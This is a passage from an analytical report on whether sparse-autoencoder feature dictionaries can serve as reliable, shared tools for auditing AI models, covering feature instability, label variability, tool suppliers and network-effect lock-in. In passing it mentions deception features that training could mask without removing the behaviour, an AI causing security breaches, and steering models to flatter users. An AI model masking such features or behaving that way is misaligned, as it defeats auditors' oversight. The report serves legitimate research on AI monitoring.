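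The test for atomic features starts from a problem with sparsity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe any coloured shape with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Training rewards the second description because it is sparser, although "blue square" adds no information.

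Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE with 2,304 features, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which suggests that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of features in small ones. These splits are approximate, since the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

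The experiments covered two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. But the results count against the idea that large enough SAEs will find such units. The researchers advise trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task. This is sensible in research, but it would make regulation harder because two auditors could both follow the advice and report different units.

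### Do the unmatched features matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the differences between seeds are less damaging than they look. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

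The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

They then deleted features from each group to see how much it contributed, removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. Even so, deleting the stable features worsened the reconstructions far more. It also worsened GPT-2's predictions far more when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of the labels for stable features. The stable features' labels more often described phrases or groups of related meanings.

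The unstable features rarely matched one by one, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, just as the two colour dictionaries cover the same plane. To test whether sharing a plane could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the 20 features in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

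This is good evidence that SAE features aren't mostly noise, but it is less useful to an auditor. The measurements are averages over many features and a broad sample of text. A feature for hiding an exploit might fire on only a few tokens in millions, so it would barely affect those averages whether or not it was stable. More training doesn't remove the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

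The match rates also vary a lot between studies:

| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | What counts as a match | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, one other SAE | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 33,000 | Encoder and decoder, one other SAE | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,000 | Decoder only, average over 95 other SAEs | 75% |
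| Lim and colleagues, $k=64$ | Pythia 70M | 8,000 | Decoder only, both of two other SAEs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, $k=256$ | Pythia 70M | 8,000 | Decoder only, both of two other SAEs | 3% |

The last two rows come from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). The 3% partly reflects failed training, since most features in that dictionary rarely or never fired. But even among the active features, only about 16% were stable.

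Lim and colleagues also tried to predict which features are stable without training many SAEs. They used six statistics from a single SAE, such as how often a feature fires. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

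The same formula worked almost as well on a Pythia model about six times larger, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. If it also works on much larger models, an auditor could check a feature's stability before citing it. A dictionary's supplier could also include only the most stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built new dictionaries from them with almost no loss of accuracy.

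### Random directions can score well too

A dictionary's supplier would normally cite test scores as evidence of its quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such scores prove. It first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features, which is a bad sign for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

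Real models have no such list of true features, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values, so training determined only when each feature fired. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted where features fired, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. These scores somewhat overstate how well random directions work, because the best ones generally came from the version whose directions could still move. With completely fixed directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. But single features from the fixed version still identified concepts such as the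 sentiment of a review with about 70% accuracy, the same as an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own units. This doesn't mean that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests. Measuring stability catches at least one failure that label scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

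*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a feature's recurrence doesn't validate its meaning. SAEs of the same type, trained on the same text, could all make the same mistake.

### Would a second auditor find the same five features?

Suppose an audit cites five features as evidence, and a second auditor trains a new dictionary to check it. If each feature has a 30% chance of a match, as in the Llama experiment, the chance that all five match is

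$$0.3^5 = 0.00243$$

or about 0.24%. On average, one or two of the five would match.

This calculation assumes that the five matches are independent and that the cited features are typical of the dictionary. Neither is likely to be quite right. Features cited together in an audit probably concern related concepts, so they may all lie in a stable part of the dictionary or all in an unstable one. In the extreme case where they match or fail together, the chance of five matches is 30%. An auditor would also tend to choose features with clear labels and strong effects, which are stable more often than average. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest much better odds for such features:

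| Chance of a match for each feature | How the features are related | Chance that all five match |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Independent | 0.24% |
| 30% | All match or none do | 30% |
| 75% | Independent | 24% |
| 95% | Independent | 77% |

Even in the last row, about one audit in four would cite a feature that the second dictionary lacks. These experiments changed only the seed. Two auditors working separately might also use different training text, dictionary sizes or hook points, which would probably lower the match rate further.

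The second dictionary may divide the same activity differently from the first, so a failed match doesn't mean the first audit was wrong. In that case, the features' names and directions would not agree, and the auditors would need to compare how the features affect the model's behaviour.

### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it further into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. If a dictionary for the base model also works on the chat model, auditors don't need to train a new one.

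By the usual measures, SAEs trained on a base model also work well on its chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on Google's base Gemma 2 models also reconstruct the activations of the chat models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with reconstructions from a base-model SAE raised the loss by nearly the same amount in the base version (0.863) and the chat version (0.886).

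For Llama 3.1 8B, *Llama Scope* (2024) reports a smaller rise in the chat version, at 0.090 against 0.162. Chat tasks may be less sensitive to errors in the activations, so the smaller rise doesn't show that the dictionary fits the chat model better. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of a model that generates text by filling in masked words, reports successful transfer in every layer except the deepest.

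These averages can hide errors in the directions that matter to an auditor. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained Gemma Scope dictionaries further on chat conversations. The overall loss hardly changed, but the cosine similarity between the direction that makes the model refuse requests and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The angle between them fell from about 31 degrees to 11.

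Gemma Scope had suggested that this sort of pattern may arise because chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, the usual loss is a poor test of whether a base dictionary covers the behaviour that chat training was meant to produce.

### Between model families

Researchers can't compare directions from different models straight away, but they can train one dictionary for several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models. At each training step, they showed the models the same images, encoded the activations of one model $i$, chosen at random, and used that sparse code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

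$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \left\| x^{(j)} - \hat{x}^{(i \to j)} \right\|$$

$x^{(j)}$ stands for the activations of model $j$, and $\hat{x}^{(i \to j)}$ for their reconstruction from model $i$'s code. A feature lowers the reconstruction error most if it means the same thing in every model.

The shared features included features for colours, shapes, parts of objects and whole objects, and the most widely shared ones tended to be the most important. DinoV2 had features that the other two models lacked. Joint training also produced shared features that did not appear in SAEs trained on each model separately. A joint dictionary therefore contains more than the features that existing dictionaries have in common, and adding or removing a model could change its features.

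*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared two language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is an SAE with a single list of features but a separate encoder and decoder for each model. It tends to favour features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and blocked them from contributing to the other's reconstruction.

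The shared features did seem to connect the two models. The researchers had used another method to find a direction that made Llama flatter its users. They then used the shared features to translate it into a direction for Qwen, and adding that direction made Qwen flatter its users in a very similar way.

The reserved features included one in Qwen for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the party feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. A translated version of the feature had almost no effect on Llama.

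The experiment can't measure what share of concepts the two models have in common, because the researchers chose how many features to reserve (5% in the main version). Most of the reserved features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The findings also depended on chance and on the size of the reserve. Across five training runs, the party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, while narrower features about topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two or three.

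A model may represent a concept even when its dictionary has no matching feature. Llama may represent the party's positions well without having a single direction that does what Qwen's does. But an auditor who used a dictionary built only for Llama as the reference for Qwen could easily miss this behaviour.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionaries separate and compared how their features are arranged. They paired features that fired on the same tokens in two models, then checked whether features close together in one dictionary had partners that were close together in the other. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more alike than when features were paired at random.

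This result applies to a selected group of features. The researchers removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which raised the scores considerably, and kept only pairs whose strongest examples shared a keyword. They also needed models that split text into the same tokens, and models from competing companies often split it differently.

### Are models converging on one representation?

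A common dictionary would be a more realistic goal if all models were coming to represent the world in the same way. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even between text and image models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

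Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in how researchers had measured similarity. Measures that compare the whole pattern of relations between inputs can give higher scores to models with longer activation vectors, even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours models with more layers because more pairs give more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs many times, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled versions produced.

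Most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern then disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained. To measure this, a researcher lists the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and calculates how much the two models' lists overlap. With $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, so ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs would give 1%. The overlap between real models was far above chance, but the distances between inputs did not show similar agreement.

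*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a real trend, so whether the overall pattern converges remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using one of the overall measures and found that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from anything they have learned about the world.

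*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. For a reference dictionary, the relevant differences are in the units. Convergence would make it easier to translate between models, but as the colour example shows, somebody would still have to choose the units even if convergence were perfect.

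### Do the labels agree?

Two auditors with the same dictionary may also describe its features differently. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the scores of labels depend on the way researchers produce and test them. They changed one step at a time: the model that writes the labels (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), the wording, the collection of text, and the random choice of example passages. For each change they calculated

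$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score when that step changes. A value near 1 means the change hardly matters, and a value near 0 means a feature's score depends almost entirely on it.

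The most stable test asks a model to use the label to pick out passages that make the feature fire. The results for two language models were:

| What changed | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Changing the labelling model mattered much less than changing the passages. Some of the effect of the text collection may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the effect of drawing new passages from the same collection. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as they would by chance. On a stricter test, which judges individual tokens, changing the labelling model also had a large effect (0.30 and 0.13).

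The labels usually looked similar even when the scores changed, so a person reading them would not have noticed a problem. A label with consistent scores can still be wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken's automated labels described one feature as about OpenAI in general, but strengthening it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

A more thorough procedure can also change the labels. *SAGE* (2025) used an AI agent to propose several explanations of a feature, write new text to test each one, and revise them. The resulting labels predicted the feature's activity better than those from existing methods, and some features received several labels instead of one.

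Agreement between labelling tools may not be independent evidence either. The tools in *SAEExplainer* and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) both learned to write labels from those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. *SAEVerbalizer* also measured success partly by agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, after filtering out poor ones. If two auditors each used one of these tools, they could get similar answers because both tools had learned from the same source.

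Much less is known about the effects of language and culture. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini both come from American companies, so the comparison by van der Ben and colleagues can't show whether a Chinese or French model would describe the same features differently. The difference might be small for a feature that fires on percentages and larger for a political one. For example, a lab in Beijing might use a different name for the feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment".

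Research on multilingual models mostly examines features rather than their labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe studies that found features associated with particular languages and studies that compared grammatical contrasts in Chinese and English. They warn that neither stronger activation in one language nor a similar arrangement of features shows that a feature has the same function in another language. To show that, researchers would have to check that the matching features track the same distinction and that changing them has the same effect. They would also need to test the same content in different scripts, because some representations depend on the writing system as well as the meaning.

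## Whose models and tools does interpretability work rely on?

Researchers outside the leading AI companies mostly study open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that define a model) anyone can download. Google and Alibaba made most of the open models that come with ready-made interpretability tools, and both publish dictionaries for them. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private but supplies several of the newest methods. Much of this work reaches researchers through Neuronpedia, a website whose small parent organisation also maintains a software library for training SAEs.

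### Open models from a few companies

The catalogue on Neuronpedia is a good guide to what an outsider can study without building tools first. In late 2026 it listed 43 models:

| Maker | Models listed | Generations of model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 12 | 4 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| EleutherAI | 1 | 1 |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share $s_k$ of a market and adding up the results:

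$$H = \sum_k s_k^2$$

The inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same concentration. For the 43 models, $H$ is about 0.33, so the list is as concentrated as if three makers had equal shares. But Google publishes each generation of Gemma in many sizes, often with separate base and chat versions. If Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 count as one item each, and other makers' models are grouped the same way, $H$ falls to about 0.18, equivalent to between five and six equal suppliers. Both figures are based on what the site offers, and researchers may use some models far more than others.

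None of the 43 is a closed model such as Claude. Computing a feature's value $f_i(x)$ requires the activation $x$, and a company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only text. Even if Anthropic published its full dictionary for Claude, outsiders would have no activations to apply it to. They have the company's own accounts, such as the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but they can't test whether the labels in those accounts are accurate on new text.

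Outsiders therefore practise on open models, which are mostly much smaller than the models regulators worry about. All but two of the 43 models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Even researchers with access to closed models often publish results on open ones, as Shone and Dunlap did, which makes their experiments easier to repeat. Relying on open models also means the public evidence for neurons comes from the same few model families as the public evidence about SAEs.

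Some open models come with conditions on their use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and Google's terms for Gemma 3 both forbid certain uses, while Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use.

### Who makes the dictionaries, and at what cost?

When Google released the first *Gemma Scope* in 2024, its researchers wrote that the high cost of training a full set of SAEs limited this kind of research outside industry. Its much larger successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat versions. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it. Google DeepMind believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

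The storage figure is easier to understand with a rough calculation. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each activation is a list of 5,000 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. Saving one activation per layer then takes

$$60 \times 5{,}000 \times 2 = 600{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

for every token. Ten billion tokens would take 6 petabytes, and that covers a single model with one hook point per layer. Gemma Scope 2 covers several models and also includes transcoders, which read the input to an MLP block and predict its output from a sparse set of features. A transcoder describes what the block does, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains.

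Alibaba's main suite is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which has two SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, 544 in all. An SAE with $F$ features for activations of length $D$ has about $2DF$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For Qwen3.5-27B, $D$ is 5,120 and $F$ is 81,920, so each SAE has about 840 million parameters. One SAE for each of the model's 64 layers adds up to about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model itself.

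The Qwen Team trained these dictionaries on text from in-house pretraining data. Other researchers can run the dictionaries, but they can't retrain them on the same text with a new seed to see which features reappear. The Qwen Team also discarded activations with extremely large values before training, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team does not specify the exact cut-off.

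Alibaba built the suite partly for developing its own models. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped this. The team then added a penalty on such features to the model's fine-tuning. An auditor should be careful about relying on features that a developer has trained against, because the training could have reduced the feature's activation without removing the behaviour. This would be a serious worry for deception, but it isn't for stray Chinese words, which anyone can see in the output.

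A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* described another suite, from a second Alibaba group working with the Beijing Institute of Technology. The group trained it on a public collection of educational web text, using 14 GPUs (the chips that train AI models). It covers the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, whereas *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models. *Qwen-Scope* keeps the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token, while the second suite learns a separate threshold for each feature, so the number of active features varies. A regulator asking for Alibaba's dictionary of Qwen3 would therefore need to specify which suite it meant. The group promised to release the second suite's weights "in the coming months".

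Many other dictionaries come from outside the lab that made the model. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai built Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and later a version for a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama. Goodfire made a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. Independent researchers have made dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. One researcher, David Chanin, is credited with five of the releases on Neuronpedia, including the SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

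Some researchers train their own dictionaries. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained them from scratch for two small Qwen3 models, using sparsify, a library from the non-profit group EleutherAI. This shows that researchers don't have to accept a big company's units, but the training used the library's default settings almost throughout. If many researchers do the same, their separate dictionaries will share one library's choices, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence than it looks.

 

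*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested 44 dictionaries from Fudan's Llama Scope, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 and Google's two suites, along with six from *Qwen-Scope*. This choice suggests which suites researchers treat as standard, though one study isn't enough to establish that. Google's and Fudan's suites exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while OpenAI's require the user to subtract the average from each activation and rescale it first. An auditor who skipped that step would get wrong readings even from a good dictionary.

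### The software libraries

Researchers also need software to run a model, read its activations and apply a dictionary. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) describes three libraries whose developers work closely together.

SAELens trains and runs SAEs. Chanin leads its development, and it belongs to Decode, as does Neuronpedia. Anthropic's circuit-tracer draws attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model contribute to an answer. It originally worked only with selected models. Michael Hanna, Chanin and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a developer of NNsight, extended it to any model in Transformers, the most common library for open models, as long as the user supplies a simple mapping of the model's parts.

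NNsight lets researchers read and change a model's activations. It comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic project set up with National Science Foundation money. NDIF runs large open models on shared machines, so researchers without their own hardware can experiment on them remotely. NDIF is the main publicly funded part of this supply chain. In January, Neuronpedia was using NNsight for several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

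By the end of August, Neuronpedia had its own engine, which it built from scratch to run all its production work and then released as open source (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site. The engine has 34 standardised hook points that keep the same names across designs from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a researcher comparing two models doesn't have to find the matching place in each one's code. It also has hook points for recent models that have several residual streams instead of one.

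The engine is also fast, with Lin reporting more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a speed-up of about seven times in a demonstration with the J-lens. Speed and convenience may spread the 34 names more effectively than any formal agreement. Lin expects many people to use the engine through AI coding agents, and suggests adding a line to the prompts for these agents that tells them to use it. Researchers who do this may never compare the engine with the alternatives.

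Rival engines are still useful, as the launch showed. Neuronpedia checked its results for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines, and found incorrect outputs in some of the others. With only one engine, nobody could have made that comparison, and an error in that engine would have affected every study that used it.

### Neuronpedia and its labels

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site first turned labelling into an online game. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But human labelling on that scale could not keep up with SAEs. By March 2025 the site had more than 60 million features and similar units from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations.

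Some of the AI models that write these labels come from companies that auditors might examine. In April 2025, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, labelling with the latest GPT and Claude models. Google supplied the features of Gemma Scope 2, but Neuronpedia was still producing pages and automatic labels for them when Chanin and colleagues wrote about the release a month after it came out. The labels that most users see can therefore come from a different organisation than the features.

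On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation describes a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons have no explanation. The release shows that the site isn't committed to SAEs. The site also offers NLAs and ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, and it asks outsiders to contribute more.

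Neuronpedia's funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic. Of the nine releases that the site features most prominently, five come from Anthropic or its Fellows programme, two from Google DeepMind, one from Fudan and one from independent researchers. Researchers browsing the site will therefore probably see Anthropic's methods first. Funding doesn't prove influence over what the site hosts, and Neuronpedia also hosts work from Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI.

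Since March 2025, anyone who dislikes Neuronpedia's choices has been able to run their own version of the site, publicly or privately, with their own models and dictionaries. They can also replace individual parts, such as the program that runs the models, and download the site's public data. A regulator could keep a private copy with its own labels, but it would have to pay for the machines and staff.

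### Who owns Goodfire?

Goodfire is the main example of a company that sells interpretability to others. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Anthropic invested in the $50 million funding round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round, and the announcement does not include the amount Anthropic invested.

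In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic is not among the nine investors it names, but the list ends with "and others", so it doesn't show whether Anthropic invested again.

OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire for at least four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's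 work.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The two companies did agree to work together, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as one of four outside assessors.

If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have decided who could use Goodfire's platform and whether Goodfire's researchers kept publishing, though people who had already downloaded Goodfire's published dictionary would have kept it. The episode shows how quickly a supplier's ownership could change, and an auditor who relied on Goodfire's tools would have had little say in the sale.

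### How concentrated is the supply?

No single company leads at every layer. Google supplies the most models on Neuronpedia and the largest suite of dictionaries, Anthropic supplies many of the newest methods, and Decode runs Neuronpedia and SAELens. Chinese organisations are also important. Alibaba makes both models and dictionaries, and it distributes *Qwen-Scope* through its own ModelScope platform as well as the American site Hugging Face, so those dictionaries would still be available if Neuronpedia closed.

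People and funding connect the independent projects to one another and to Anthropic. Chanin made many of the independent SAEs, leads SAELens and helped to extend Anthropic's circuit-tracer. Anthropic helps to fund Neuronpedia and has invested in Goodfire. These connections make it easier for tools to work together, but a few people's decisions can also affect several layers of the tooling at once.

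Some layers are much easier to replace than others. Neuronpedia built a new engine within months of adopting NNsight for several models, and a research group can train a dictionary for a small model with free software. A full suite of dictionaries for a large model costs far more, so companies do most of that work. Outsiders have the least control over which models are available, because they can only study what a developer chooses to release. The newest Meta model in Neuronpedia's catalogue is Llama 3.3, from December 2024. Researchers can keep using old Llama models, but they will learn less and less from them about the systems companies currently sell.

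## How do network effects make one standard win?

Auditors may converge on a single interpretability tool, even an inferior one, because a tool is often more useful when other people use it too. Economists call this a network effect. It can happen even though many of these tools are free and each auditor could use the one that works best.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three ways a network effect can arise, and each has a counterpart in interpretability. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call, and a feature dictionary is more useful to an auditor when other auditors' reports use the same features. A popular computer attracts more software, just as a popular dictionary attracts more labels, tutorials and code. Foreign cars sold slowly at first because few mechanics knew them, and an auditor with an unusual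 dictionary would similarly have trouble finding colleagues who know its faults. Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, counts everyone who buys a compatible product as part of the same network, so the users of two rival dictionaries could form one network if they could read each other's results.

### A worse dictionary with more users

In its simplest form, the value of a dictionary to one user is

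$$U = m + b\,n$$

where $m$ is the dictionary's own merit, $b$ is the benefit from each other user, and $n$ is the number of other users. Suppose dictionary A has a merit of 6 and 100 users, dictionary B has a merit of 10 and no users, and $b$ is 0.05. These numbers are invented.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Own merit | 6 | 10 |
| Current users | 100 | 0 |
| Value to a newcomer | 6 + 0.05 × 100 = 11 | 10 |
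| Value to each person if all 101 used it | 11 | 15 |

The newcomer chooses A, although everyone would be better off if they all used B. Nobody is being foolish, since anyone who then left A alone would drop from 11 to 10. A newcomer prefers A whenever

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{m_B - m_A}{b} = \frac{4}{0.05} = 80$$

so with no users on B, A wins as soon as it has more than 80.

Katz and Shapiro instead write a buyer's willingness to pay as $r + v(y^e)$, where $r$ is the buyer's basic interest in the product and $v(y^e)$ is the value of a network of expected size $y^e$. The function $v$ rises more and more slowly, because the thousandth user adds less than the tenth. If the benefit in the example stopped growing after 60 users, A could never be worth more than 6 + 3 = 9, and newcomers would choose B however many people used A. Lock-in is therefore possible only if the maximum network benefit is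 larger than the difference in merit.

Buyers also choose based on how large they expect each network to be. If all 101 people expect everyone else to use B, each compares 15 from B with 6 from A, and they all move. If they expect everyone else to stay on A, they stay too. Katz and Shapiro show that several outcomes can be stable for this reason, and that a supplier can come to dominate because buyers expect it to.

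### How small events can decide the winner

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asks how one of two technologies first gets ahead. He imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, the rest follow, so an event as small as a dog running into the road on the first day could determine which side everyone uses.

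His formal model has two types of adopter, who arrive in random order and prefer different technologies. Suppose auditors who test for cyberattacks prefer dictionary A by 4 points, auditors who test for manipulation prefer B by 4 points, and the two groups are equally common. At first everyone picks their favourite, and A's lead rises and falls like a running count of heads minus tails. But once A is more than 80 users ahead, its network benefit outweighs the manipulation auditors' 4-point preference for B, so they choose A as well and B gains no more users.

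With these numbers, it would take about 6,500 arrivals on average for either dictionary to get that far ahead, a lot for a field as small as AI auditing. If each user added 0.5 instead of 0.05, a lead of nine would be enough, and reaching it would take about 81 arrivals on average. With the original 0.05, starting with 40 users would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 75%.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that the winner need not be the better technology, and that nobody can predict the winner from adopters' preferences alone. He adds that small incentives may fail to dislodge the winner, and that adopters who rationally anticipate other people's choices can make lock-in worse.

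Two of the 1983 model's assumptions fit interpretability badly. It assumes that adopters make one permanent choice, but auditors have to choose again when a new AI model comes out. It also assumes that nobody promotes either technology, but Google, Anthropic and Alibaba all put money and staff into spreading their own tools.

### How a regulator could tip the choice

A regulator could change which dictionary wins by switching its own staff, without ordering anyone else to switch. Suppose 11 of A's 100 users work for the regulator, and it moves them to B, which had no users. A newcomer now gets 6 + 0.05 × 89 = 10.45 from A and 10 + 0.05 × 11 = 10.55 from B. The newcomer chooses B, which makes B more attractive to the next one.

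The regulator could just as easily tip the choice towards A, the worse dictionary. Suppose A has only 50 users, so newcomers prefer B by 10 points to 8.5. The regulator then publishes a reporting template that uses A's feature names, which saves each user of A work worth two points. A is now worth 10.5, so newcomers choose it. The template has cut the number of users A needs to match B from 80 to 40, and the official who wrote it may have picked A's names only because they were convenient.

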